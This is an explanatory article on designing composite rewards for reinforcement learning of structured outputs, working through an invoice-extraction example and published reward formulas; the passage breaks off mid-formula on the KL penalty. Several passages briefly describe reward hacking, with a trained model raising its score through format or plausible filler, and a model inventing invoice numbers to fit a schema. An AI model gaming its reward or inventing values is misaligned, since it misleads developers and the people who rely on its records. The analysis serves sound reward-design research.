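# Composite rewards for structured outputs: how weighted terms and penalties shape what a trained model optimises

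## What a composite reward is, with a worked example

A composite reward is one number that a training program computes from several scores of the same output, called terms, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Developers use composite rewards in reinforcement learning, in which an optimiser adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. When a language model fills in database records, for example, one term may measure how many values are correct and another whether the record is well formed, while a penalty (a term that lowers the reward when a fault appears) may count the values that the model made up. The designer chooses the weights, which determine how much a shortfall on one term matters compared with a shortfall on another.

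### Structured outputs and schemas

A structured output is one that a program must be able to parse, i.e., split into parts by fixed rules. The most common format is JSON, which writes a record as names and values inside braces. Other examples are XML, which marks the parts of a text with tags, and tool calls, in which a model names a function and supplies its arguments. A person reading a reply with a missing brace will hardly notice, but a program that expects JSON will stop. Hu and Wu (2025) call this difficulty the "Structure Gap" in *RL-Struct* and measure it as the total probability that a model gives to invalid strings for a given prompt.

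A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and nesting that a structured output must have. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats a schema as a list of rules that determine which JSON documents belong to a set. A validator applies these rules, and under the draft its result must depend only on the schema and the document. A reward based on validation can therefore check that the date field holds a string, but not that the date is correct, because the validator has no access to the invoice from which the date should come.

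Fitting a schema is also stricter than being valid JSON. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, distinguishes an older "JSON mode", which produces valid JSON, from a newer feature that also makes the output follow the developer's schema. Even with the newer feature, the output can fail to match the schema, e.g., when the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit halfway through a record.

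Hu and Wu tested whether software that forces the form of an output makes it unnecessary to train for that form. On a recipe-writing task, they ran a model of four billion parameters with Outlines, a program that blocks every next token (the word or word fragment a model produces at one step) that would break the schema. Validity rose to 100%, but speed fell to about 15 tokens a second, against about 90 for a fine-tuned copy of the model without the constraint. Content accuracy was 79.5%, against the copy's 80.0%. A model trained with reinforcement learning reached only 92.1% validity, but it ran at full speed and its content accuracy was 84.5%. The slowdown with Outlines may be particular to their set-up. The lack of improvement in content accuracy is less surprising, because a rule about form cannot supply a correct value.

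### How a reward changes a policy

A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, so it also defines a probability distribution over whole outputs. For one invoice, it might produce a certain record 30% of the time, a slightly different one 10% of the time, and many others rarely. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. Training aims to raise the policy's expected reward, which is the average reward over all outputs, weighted by their probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model, describes the reward as the source of the training signal, which decides the direction of the optimisation.

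Most of the work on structured outputs discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of outputs from the current policy (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), scores each one, and uses the group's average score as a baseline. An output that scores above the average has a positive advantage, and one that scores below it has a negative advantage (*OR Else*, 2026). The advantage determines how strongly the optimiser raises or lowers the probability of that output. GRPO does not need the second network, typically about the same size as the policy, that an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains to estimate the baseline.

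The effect of a score therefore depends on the other scores in its group. An output worth 2.5 gains probability in a group that averages 2 and loses probability in one that averages 3. If every output in a group has the same score, the comparison gives the optimiser no direction. *FinixDoc* (2026), a work on parsing financial documents, considers GRPO particularly suitable for such documents because their reward naturally combines several different metrics. This is right insofar as GRPO needs only a single total for each output, but that total does not record which term produced it.

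### Why designers add terms

The simplest reward for a record is 1 if everything in it is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose an untrained policy gets an invoice fully right once in a hundred attempts. About 85% of the time, a group of 16 outputs will contain no correct record. All 16 will then score 0, and the policy will learn nothing from that invoice. Terms that give partial credit produce differences in reward within the group while fully correct records are still rare.

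Validity can be just as scarce. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that JSON is so sensitive to small format errors that a pass-or-fail check gives a sparse signal, which is hard to optimise. It replaces the check with a validator that gives more detailed scores. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses a similar method. Its reward includes a small bonus for outputs that contain the required tags in the right order and a larger one for outputs that match the exact layout, so that the policy can reach the loose pattern before the strict one. Eight of the nine terms in that reward concern form, and the other concerns content.

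Designers also add terms to help the program that reads the output. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) gives 1 or 0 for the correct use of tags that separate the model's reasoning from its answer, because later processing relies on that separation. The scorer may rely on it too. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) require answer tags so that their program can find and grade the answer automatically, and a correct answer without the tags would receive no reward.

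There is some evidence against adding a term for format. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, cites work in which models given a well-designed prompt and rewarded only for accuracy still learned the requested format quickly. The survey adds that format rewards may encourage reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward in a way that doesn't serve, or harms, what the designer wanted. The survey covers reasoning models, whose format may be just two pairs of tags. The finding may not carry over to nested records, which can go wrong in many more ways.

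### The proxy and the intended goal

The intended goal is what the designer wants from the output, and the proxy is the measured reward that stands in for it. For invoices, the intended goal might be a record that lets an accounts department pay without checking the original. The proxy is limited to what a program can compute thousands of times an hour, such as a comparison with an annotator's answer. During training, Hu and Wu measure content by its word overlap with a reference answer, which they call an imperfect proxy for semantic quality. When they checked failed outputs by hand, most of those from their trained model were valid JSON with incorrect values.

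The proxy and the intended goal diverged more sharply in Sarangi and Salam's experiment. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what the characters in a story believe, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. On FANToM, one of the training datasets, accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, which they kept out of training, every version of the trained model scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model had already scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step. The intended goal was a general ability to reason about beliefs, but the proxy was correct answers to a particular set of questions. Different weights would hardly have helped, since both terms scored answers to that same set.

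### The invoice example

Consider a model that extracts four fields from an invoice: the supplier, the date, the total and the purchase-order number, which is the buyer's own reference for the order. The text of the invoice gives the supplier, the date and the total but no purchase-order number. The right value for that field is therefore null, the value with which JSON marks an absence. The fully correct record might look like this:

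```
{"supplier": "Harrow Paper Ltd", "date": "2026-03-14",
 "total": 418.60, "purchase_order": null}
```

Extracting fields from invoices is a common task. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) lists the invoice number, date, supplier and totals among the fields that extraction systems return, and gives scores for each field. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,656 images of receipts and invoices and defined 19 fields. Many of these fields are legitimately empty on a given document (a restaurant bill has no place of departure). When a document had no invoice number, Google's Gemini-3-Pro often fabricated a plausible one to satisfy the schema. Across all fields, the researchers counted 516 hallucinations from Gemini and 248 from a much smaller model they had trained for the task.

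The reward for the example has four terms:

R = wa·A + wv·V + wf·F − wh·H

- A, for accuracy, is the share of the four fields that are right.
- V, for validity, is 1 if the output parses and fits the schema, and 0 otherwise.
- F, for format, is 1 if the output sits in the requested wrapper, here a pair of answer tags, and 0 otherwise.
- H, for invented content, is the share of fields that hold a value the text does not support.

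The weights are wa, wv, wf and wh. A program can compute all four terms given the invoice and a reference answer. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for structured outputs from models that read images, also relies on this when it trains a model on both field accuracy and schema compliance.

Published rewards have no standard weights. *DeepSeek-R1* adds accuracy and format with equal weight, as do Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *IE-Critic-R1*, for a model that grades edited images. Sarangi and Salam make a correct answer worth ten times as much as the right format. Hu and Wu instead give correct content less weight (0.5) than valid JSON or the presence of the required keys (1 each). The table below scores five possible outputs for the invoice, once with every weight at 1 and once with weights of 4 for accuracy, 1 for validity, 0.5 for format and 1 for invented content.

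| Output | A | V | F | H | R, weights 1, 1, 1, 1 | R, weights 4, 1, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2. Right values, no wrapper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 3. Invented order number | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| 4. Every field null | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 5. Does not parse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Output 3 loses reward twice for a single fault, because the invented order number makes one of its four fields both wrong and unsupported. With equal weights, its total is 0.75 + 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 2.5.

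Output 4, the empty record, has an accuracy of 0.25 because null is the correct value for the order number. It also passes the validator, since the schema allows null in all four fields, any of which may be absent from an invoice. A schema that required a supplier would reject it. Wang and colleagues kept their reward for a correctly empty field modest so that the policy would not learn to return empty strings for everything.

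Output 5 has its wrapper but is missing something such as a closing brace. The scorer can't read any of its fields, so the output gets no accuracy reward and no penalty for invention.

With equal weights, the empty record (2.25) and the record with the invented order number both score higher than the correct record without a wrapper (2). Most accounts departments would disagree with that ranking, because a programmer can add a missing wrapper with a line of code, but somebody has to reread the invoice to fill the empty record, and the invented number may enter the ledger unnoticed. The second set of weights ranks the five outputs in the order the table lists them.

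Suppose the five outputs form one GRPO group. With equal weights, their average reward is 2.15. The correct record without a wrapper scores below that average and the empty record scores above it, so training would make the correct record less likely and the empty one more likely. With the second set of weights, the average is 3.55 and both effects reverse. A real group would contain other outputs in other proportions, and its average would shift as the policy changed, so the totals in the table show only what would happen in this group.

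## The terms of the reward and the rules for combining them

A program can compute each term of the invoice reward in several ways, and the method determines which mistakes lower the reward. A date in an unexpected format may count as a full error under one measure of accuracy and as no error under another. The rule for combining the terms also affects the reward, since the same scores can produce a high total when the program adds them and zero when it multiplies them.

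### Accuracy

Exact match gives 1 to an answer that equals the reference and 0 to any other. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model that searches Wikipedia for answers to factual questions. It suits such questions because the answer is usually a short name or a date. Applied to a whole record, exact match gives 0 both to an output with one wrong field and to an output with four wrong fields. It also gives 0 to "14 March 2026" where the reference has "2026-03-14", unless the program first converts both to a common form.

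The share of correct fields, which the invoice example uses, gives credit for partial success. It counts every field equally, so a wrong total lowers the reward only as much as a misspelt supplier name. For nested records, the designer must also decide what counts as a field. *Think Inside the JSON* trains a model of 1.5 billion parameters to fill in hierarchical production records for biomanufacturing, and its reward compares the value under each key with the reference. The published algorithm does not descend into nested objects. If the training program follows it literally, one wrong figure deep inside a section makes the whole section count as wrong.

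For free text, Hu and Wu use the F1 score, which rewards overlapping words. It combines precision (P, the share of the output's words that occur in the reference) with recall (R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the output):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the model writes "Harrow Paper Mills Ltd" for "Harrow Paper Ltd", precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. Word-level F1 is a sensible way to score cooking instructions, since two good recipes rarely agree word for word, but it is much less suitable for invoices. The example's filled fields contain five words, counting the date and the total as one each, so a record with a total of 814.60 instead of 418.60 still scores 0.8. If the program pools the words of the whole record, it also ignores which field each word is in, so swapping two values does not change the score.

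A reward can also give partial credit for a number that is close to the right one. In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) train models on school mathematics problems and give 4 points for the right number and 1.5 for a number within 10% of it. A near miss in a long calculation may well reflect mostly sound work. But on the example invoice, the same tolerance would give credit for a total of 460, which would make the accounts department overpay by more than 40.

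Some faults of content are hard to express as a rule. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, small models diagnose where a software agent has strayed from its task and give a written reason. Generic filler would pass the reward's eight checks on form, so for the ninth term a larger model with 14 billion parameters reads the prompt and the output and gives a score between 0 and 1. Concrete and correct content scores 1, generic content scores 0.5, and content that is empty, invented or contradictory scores 0. The larger model's instructions tell it to ignore formatting, which the other terms already cover. The researchers warn that such a judge may overvalue long, plausible reasoning, and that the model being trained may learn to produce it without becoming more accurate.

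### Validity

The simplest validity term runs a parser on the output and gives 1 if it parses without error. A JSON parser accepts any well-formed text, including an empty pair of braces. A schema check is stricter but still accepts wrong values of the right type.

A designer who knows the right value in advance can write it into the schema. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* does this in SchemaBench, a collection of about 40,000 schemas for training and testing. In some tasks, a field's description asks for a particular phrase in base64, an encoding of data as plain letters and digits. The researchers put the expected value, or a pattern for it, in the schema, so the validator rejects anything else. Doing this for invoices would require a different schema for every document, and each schema would in effect contain the reference answer.

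The same work replaces a pass-or-fail check with a graded validator, which scores an output by its share of correct tokens. When the text fails to parse, for example because of a missing comma, the validator splits it at the error, adds control characters and checks the rest. An output with one early fault can therefore still earn credit for the remainder.

The researchers compared the two validators on a Llama model with three billion parameters. Before training, 28.5% of its outputs passed the SchemaBench tests. After training on 10,000 samples, the figure was 31.2% with the pass-or-fail check and 35.6% with the graded validator. Letting the model write short comments inside the record about its structure produced a larger gain, raising the pass rate to 44.9%. The validator ignores these comments, but they give the model a chance to reason before each value.

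The share of correct tokens is also a poor measure of whether a record is usable. In a 200-token record, a missing bracket may lower the score by half a percent, even though it stops the receiving program from reading the record at all. The graded validator measures how close an output is to being valid, which is useful for training but would be misleading as a final test.

Most of the SchemaBench training tasks ask for any record that fits the schema, so there is no correct content to learn. The researchers also tested their fully trained models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to choose a tool and supply its arguments. Practice in producing valid records carried over to tool calls in both the eight-billion-parameter and the three-billion-parameter model, but it did better than training on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) only in the larger one. The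 larger model's overall score rose from 24.1% to 70.1% with reinforcement learning, while a copy trained with supervised fine-tuning reached 52.7%. The smaller model scored 57.0% after reinforcement learning and 64.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

### Format

A format term usually searches the output for a pattern, such as an opening tag followed by a closing tag. An output may match the pattern even if the tags are empty, the answer inside them is wrong, or extra text follows the closing tag. The next program may have no use for that extra text, so *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework* deducts a small amount in proportion to how much of it there is.

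In the reward used by Chawla and colleagues, three terms that reward form can contribute 3.5 of the maximum 7.5 points. The format term gives points for each of four tags, up to 1.5 for the complete set, and deducts 0.5 for a duplicated tag. A second term gives up to 1 point for the presence of the solution tags, which the format term already rewards. A third gives up to 1 point for visible calculation steps.

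Chawla and colleagues describe correctness as the dominant signal, and a correct answer without tags or steps earns 4.1, more than the 3.5 for perfect form alone. But an answer within 10% of the right number earns 1.5 for being close, which brings its total to 5 if its form is perfect. Within a group, training would therefore favour a near miss with perfect form over a correct answer without tags or steps.

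### Invented content

An output can contain fields that the schema does not define, or it can put unsupported values into defined fields. The first fault is easy to detect, but a schema check catches it only if the schema forbids additional fields, and JSON Schema allows them by default. *Think Inside the JSON* penalises extra fields in its accuracy score, which divides the number of matching fields by the number of distinct keys across the output and the reference. If a model got all four invoice fields right but added an invented due date, it would score 4/5 instead of 1. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework* applies the same kind of fraction to key names alone and gives the full bonus only for an exact match.

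To detect unsupported values, a program can search the invoice text for each value in the record. This would catch the invented purchase-order number but miss a delivery date entered as the invoice date, because the delivery date occurs in the text. The search can also flag a correct value, such as a date the model has converted from "14 March 2026", so the program needs to recognise equivalent notations here too.

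In the example reward, the misplaced delivery date therefore lowers accuracy without adding to the penalty for invented content, whereas the invented order number does both. Without the penalty, the reward would still count the order number as wrong, but it would treat an invention and a misreading as equally serious.

### Length

Designers use length terms to discourage rambling or to encourage complete records. Hu and Wu deduct a fixed amount when an output's length falls outside a given range. *Think Inside the JSON* takes the lengths of the output and the reference and divides the shorter by the longer. It then averages this ratio with the share of matching fields and rounds the result to one decimal place.

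Half of that score does not depend on any value being right. A record with the correct keys, four wrong values and the correct length would receive 0.5. The invoice record with null in every field would receive 0.5 if the program measures length in characters, or 0.6 if it counts fields. In long records, rounding can also give two outputs of different quality the same reward. In a record with 30 fields, one more correct value raises the average by less than 0.02, a difference that rounding usually removes.

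The trained model did best of the five models in the paper's own test on about 6,500 rows, filling an average of 62.4% of fields correctly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 42.9%, and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 averaged 41.4%. This is weak evidence for the reward because supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples followed the reinforcement learning, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

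Length terms can also conflict with terms for content. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework* rewards compact outputs, but the judge in the same reward gives higher scores to fuller reasoning. In one of the two trained models, the average score for total length fell from 0.14 to 0.08 while the judge's score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. The researchers considered this a good trade-off and suggested changing the weight of the length term.

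### A published reward taken apart

Hu and Wu's reward for their recipe-writing model, RL-Struct, contains most of these terms. The table gives each term's formula, its weight and the most it can add to the total.

| Term | How the program computes it | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 if the parser accepts the output | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Structure | 1 if every required key is present | 1.0 | 1.0 |
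| Format | 0.5 for markdown formatting plus 0.3 for the label "json" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Correctness | F1 against the reference answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length | −0.1 if the length is outside the range | 0.1 | 0 |

The published formulas and weights give a maximum reward of 2.9, but the caption of a training curve gives a theoretical maximum of 3.2. The length formula already contains a factor of 0.1, so multiplying it by the weight leaves a penalty of 0.01, too small to matter much beside the other terms.

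A valid record with the right keys, the right format and worthless content earns 2.4, or 83% of the maximum, while a record with perfect content but a missing brace earns 1.9. Hu and Wu intended this order because they wanted the model to master syntax before content. As a result, the average reward can climb most of the way to its maximum before the model writes any useful recipes.

To find out what the terms contributed, Hu and Wu removed three of them, one at a time, and trained the model again.

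| Reward | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without validity | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without structure | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without format | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Each of the two large drops is in the property that the removed term measures. Without the structure term, the model still produced valid JSON but left out required keys in more than half of its outputs. Without the validity term, it produced valid JSON less often than the supervised fine-tuned copy of the same model (72.1%), so training on the other terms did not teach it syntax.

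That second run's structural accuracy is also well above its share of valid JSON. If both percentages count outputs, at least 17% of the outputs had the right structure but did not parse. This is possible because the structure formula only checks whether the required key names occur in the output, which a program can do even when the JSON is broken. The formula also does not account for extra keys, and no other term in the reward penalises them directly, but Hu and Wu report 85% fewer structural inventions than in the supervised copy.

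All four runs included the correctness term, so the experiment cannot show how much that term contributed to content accuracy, which stayed between 83% and 85%. Another comparison suggests that the contribution may be modest. Hu and Wu also trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Their pairs contrasted valid with invalid JSON, and content accuracy still reached 82.0%.

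Two of the terms also appear to conflict. The format term rewards markdown, in which a record normally stands between code fences (lines of three backticks, the first often followed by the label "json"). The validity formula passes the whole output to Python's JSON parser, which would reject it at the first backtick. If the training program did exactly this, a perfect record could earn 2.5 without a fence or 1.9 with one, but not 2.9.

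Removing the format term lowered the share of valid JSON by 3.9 points, but it should have raised the share if the markdown fence that the term rewards broke the parser. Most likely the program strips the fence before parsing, although the published formula has no such step. The system prompt on the released model's page (Freakz3z, *Qwen-JSON*) also conflicts with the format term, because the prompt limits output to JSON without markdown.

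The same prompt asks for an object with two fields, "reasoning" and "answer", and puts the recipe inside the second field as a string. The parser treats this string as plain characters, so if the recipe is missing a brace, the outer object is still valid JSON, and the validity term gives full credit for a recipe that the next program cannot read. A designer who uses this layout has to parse the recipe separately.

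The preprint also contains errors that warrant some caution. It expands GRPO as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization", which is not the method's name, and it reports the untrained model's structural accuracy on a mathematics task as 25.5% in the text but 15.2% in the table. Such errors do not explain the two large drops in the removal experiment, which are many times the reported margins of error (two points or less), but they are a good reason not to rely on differences of a point or two.

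### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding, the method Outlines uses, can replace the validity term when the model is in use, because it guarantees valid syntax as long as the output is complete.

In Hu and Wu's comparison, the model constrained by Outlines scored five points lower on content than the model trained by reinforcement learning. The constraint is unlikely to be the cause, because the supervised model scored hardly any better without it. The reinforcement learning model was also trained with a reward for overlap with reference recipes, which is part of the content score. The comparison doesn't include the reinforcement learning model constrained by Outlines, which might combine valid syntax with the better content. Hu and Wu suggest a combination of this kind as future work.

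They also acknowledge that constrained decoding can follow a new schema immediately, while a model trained on one schema may need retraining for the next. Their figures do not capture this advantage. However, *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that constraints can lower output quality, particularly with complex schemas, and *Think Inside the JSON* mentions that it is difficult to write a schema that is neither too loose nor too tight.

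If training uses constrained decoding, the reward may not need a validity term, because every complete output gets the same validity score. Adding the same number to the reward of each output in a group does not change how the outputs compare, so the designer can concentrate on accuracy and invented content.

### Sums, gates, products and conditional bonuses

Most of the rewards discussed so far are sums, so a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. With a gate, an output that fails a required condition cannot make up for it on other terms. *Think Inside the JSON* sets its JSON reward to zero if the answer tags are empty or the text between them does not parse, and compares fields and lengths only if the output passes both checks. The invoice reward has a partial gate. An output that the parser cannot read gets no credit for accuracy but can still get the half point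 for its wrapper, which it would lose if the gate applied to the entire sum.

If the reward is the product of accuracy, validity and format terms, a zero on any of them makes the total zero. A penalty H must be converted before it can be a factor, e.g., to 1 − H. Products also shrink quickly. For example, three factors of 0.8 give about 0.51.

Zhu and colleagues use what looks like a conditional bonus, in which the effect of format depends on whether the answer is right. A right answer scores 1, minus 0.2 if the format is faulty. A wrong answer scores 0.2 if the format is fully correct, 0.1 if it at least has the answer tags, and 0 otherwise. They intend the deduction to prevent reward hacking and the small bonuses to guide the model towards the right format while its answers are still wrong.

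The rule is closer to a plain sum than its formula suggests. Let C be 1 for a correct answer, G be 1 for a correct format and T be 1 if the answer tags are present. The terms of the formula then rearrange to

R = 0.8·C + 0.2·G + 0.1·(1 − C)·(1 − G)·T

The first two parts are a weighted sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Only the last part is conditional, and it contributes at most 0.1. A bonus that truly depended on the answer would reward format only when C is 1, so a well-formatted wrong answer would receive no reward.

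The table shows the scores of the five invoice outputs under four rules. The sum uses the weights 4, 1, 0.5 and 1, and the gate sets that sum to zero if the record is invalid. The product is accuracy times validity times format. In the last column, an answer is correct only if all four fields are right, and a missing wrapper counts as a format fault.

| Output | Sum | Gate on validity | Product | Rule of Zhu and colleagues |
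|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right values, no wrapper | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Invented order number | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Every field null | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Does not parse | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The product gives a correct record without a wrapper the same zero as a record that does not parse, although the missing wrapper is easy to repair. Multiplying by a term is reasonable only if failing it makes the output useless, and whether a missing wrapper does that depends on the program that reads the record. The last column gives the same score to the record with an invented order number and the empty record. This happens because exact match gives all wrong records the same score, and it has little to do with the combining rule.

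Gates can also interact badly with penalties. Suppose an invalid record scores 0 and the penalty for invented content can push a valid record below 0. An invalid record then scores higher than a valid one with several invented details, and training will make invalid records more likely in groups that contain only these two kinds of output. The designer can avoid this by scoring every invalid record below the lowest score a valid one can receive.

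### What a sum cannot distinguish

Training raises the average reward of a policy, and the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its terms. With accuracy A, validity V and the average over outputs written as E,

E[wa·A + wv·V] = wa·E[A] + wv·E[V]

The right-hand side does not contain any information about whether the accurate outputs and the valid outputs are the same ones.

Two policies for the invoice can have the same average reward under a weighted sum of accuracy and validity, even if only one of them ever produces a record that is both correct and valid. Suppose half of the first policy's outputs fit the schema but have four wrong values, and the other half have four right values but add a currency field, which a strict schema rejects. Half of the second policy's outputs are perfect records, and the other half have no right values and don't fit the schema. Both policies average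 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on validity, so their weighted sums are equal for every choice of weights. A program that accepts only valid records would get a correct record from half of the second policy's outputs and from none of the first's.

A product does distinguish them, because its average includes the covariance of the terms, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

E[A·V] = E[A]·E[V] + Cov(A, V)

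For the first policy, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the second, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the share of outputs that are both right and valid.

Under a sum, a record that is both right and valid still gets the highest total, so a policy that reached the maximum would be perfect under either rule. The choice of rule matters during training, before the policy reaches that maximum. With equal weights, every output of the first policy scores 1, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The second policy's outputs score 2 or 0, which gives training a clear direction. If accuracy has the larger weight, the first policy will shift towards right but invalid records, and if validity has the larger weight, it will shift towards valid but wrong ones. It improves on both terms only once it happens to sample a record that is right and valid.

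The same problem affects published results. Hu and Wu report 92.1% valid JSON and 89.7% structural accuracy as separate averages. If both are percentages of outputs, the share that passes both tests could be anywhere between 81.8% and 89.7%. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the share of outputs that are usable in every respect, whatever rule the reward follows.

### The cost of a gate

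A gate or a product reflects the needs of the receiving program better than a sum, but it gives no signal when no output passes. If each output passes with probability p, all n outputs in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^n. On the SchemaBench tasks that require special characters inside strings, the untrained three-billion-parameter Llama model in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* passed 8.4% of the time. At that rate, every output would fail in about 25% of groups of 16 and about 70% of groups of four, the size used in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework* and by Chawla and colleagues. Both estimates assume that all prompts are equally difficult. In practice, failures cluster on the hardest prompts, and the model learns least from those.

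One passing output in a group is enough to train the policy to pass the gate, but the accuracy term behind the gate can influence which valid record training favours only when at least two outputs pass. At a pass rate of 8.4%, that would happen in only about 39% of groups of 16.

This problem disappears as the policy improves. Hu and Wu's untrained model produced valid JSON 35.2% of the time on their mathematics task, so fewer than one in a thousand groups of 16 outputs would contain no valid JSON. A gate on the parser would therefore have caused little difficulty on that task, even at the start of training. A gate on the full schema, or on every field being correct, could still have been too strict.

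When few outputs pass the condition, designers can lessen the problem by replacing it with a graded score, as the graded validator does, or by giving failing outputs a small bonus, like the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues give for answer tags. Both bring back some of the weakness of a sum, because the policy again earns reward for unusable outputs. The smaller that reward is compared with the reward for a correct and valid record, the less the policy gains by producing them.

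## How weights set the trade-offs between terms

The effect of giving accuracy a weight of 4 depends on the other weights and on how much each term varies from one output to the next. For a given prompt, a policy maximises its expected reward by always producing the output with the highest total, so only the differences between totals matter. Adding 10 to every total leaves their order unchanged, as does multiplying every weight by the same positive number, e.g., replacing weights of 4 and 1 with 8 and 2.

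### Trade-off ratios and ranges

Such a multiplication also leaves the quotient of any two weights unchanged. This quotient is the trade-off ratio, and it shows how much of one term the reward gives up for a unit of the other. If accuracy changes by ΔA and format by ΔF, the total stays the same when

wa·ΔA + wf·ΔF = 0, or ΔF = −(wa/wf)·ΔA

With weights of 4 for accuracy and 0.5 for format, the ratio is 8, so gaining the wrapper offsets an accuracy loss of 1/8, half the loss from one wrong field. Equal weights are not a neutral choice, because the ratio is then 1 and the wrapper offsets four wrong fields.

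The effect of the ratio between weights depends on the scale of each term. If a program scores accuracy out of 10 instead of from 0 to 1, every difference in accuracy becomes ten times as large, as if the designer had multiplied the accuracy weight, wa, by ten. Two projects that both give accuracy a weight of 1 may therefore make very different trade-offs.

A term's influence depends on how much its value varies across the outputs the policy actually produces. A policy that always gets at least three of the four invoice fields right can gain at most 0.25·wa by improving its accuracy. If it also always includes the wrapper, the format term adds the same amount to every output's reward and has no influence, however large its weight.

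A term's weight multiplied by its range gives the largest difference in the rest of the reward that the term can overturn. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses this product to set a bonus for models that search for evidence before they answer. The reward is the answer's F1 score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving evidence. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bonus is at most 0.25 and can't lift an answer with an F1 of 0 above one with an F1 of 1.

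That guarantee covers only large differences in F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 and full retrieval progress scores 0.85, more than an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and no progress. The researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved outputs, in groups of five, to check how often the bonus would change the order. They counted how many of 2,617 pairs with unequal F1 scores were reversed and how many advantages changed sign. Such a check can be run on the scores of existing outputs without further training.

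### Which invoice record wins

Written out in terms of the weights, the totals of the five invoice outputs are as follows.

| Output | Total |
|---|---|
| 1. Fully right | wa + wv + wf |
| 2. Right values, no wrapper | wa + wv |
| 3. Invented order number | 0.75·wa + wv + wf − 0.25·wh |
| 4. Every field null | 0.25·wa + wv + wf |
| 5. Does not parse | wf |

The first four outputs are all valid, so wv cancels from every comparison between them. Raising the validity weight from 1 to 100 would put the unparseable output further below them but would not raise the correct record relative to the empty one.

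The empty record beats the correct record without a wrapper when 0.25·wa + wf > wa, or

wf > 0.75·wa

The record with the invented order number beats it when 0.75·wa + wf − 0.25·wh > wa, or

wf > 0.25·(wa + wh)

With equal weights, wf is 1 and the two thresholds are 0.75 and 0.5, so both of the worse records get the higher reward. With weights of 4, 1, 0.5 and 1, wf would have to exceed 3 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, so neither does. Designers can also start with the order they want and use such inequalities to look for weights that produce it.

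A larger penalty for invented content raises the second threshold but not the first. It can also make other outputs score higher than the record with the invented number. The empty record does so when wh > 2·wa, and the unparseable output does so when wh > 3·wa + 4·wv. With the other weights at 1, a penalty weight above 7 would therefore make an unparseable output score higher than a record with a single invented field.

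Output 1 has the best possible score on every term, so it wins under every choice of positive weights. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *AlphaBet*. They train a model to search dated news and forecast events, and their reward combines a forecast score with penalties for malformed answers and unknown tool names. They assume that some policy makes the best possible forecasts and passes every format check. Penalties can only lower the total reward, so no policy can exceed the best forecast score. The assumed policy reaches that score, and any policy that matches it must also forecast as well as possible and incur no penalty. Under this assumption, the weights of the format penalties cannot change which forecasts are best.

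The weights affect the optimum when the policy cannot reach an output that is best on every term. A model may be unable to read a faint scan, or it may produce the right record so rarely that training never samples it. The terms may also conflict, as validity and format do in Hu and Wu's published formulas.

If the model cannot reach output 1 for one of these reasons, any of the next three records can score highest. The empty record scores highest when wf exceeds 0.75·wa and wh exceeds 2·wa. The record with the invented number scores highest when wh is below 2·wa and wf exceeds 0.25·(wa + wh). The correct record without a wrapper scores highest when wf is below both of its thresholds.

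### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training programs also subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started as. Without this penalty, the policy may settle on a few outputs that exploit errors in the reward. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. If π0 is the starting model and π the policy, training maximises

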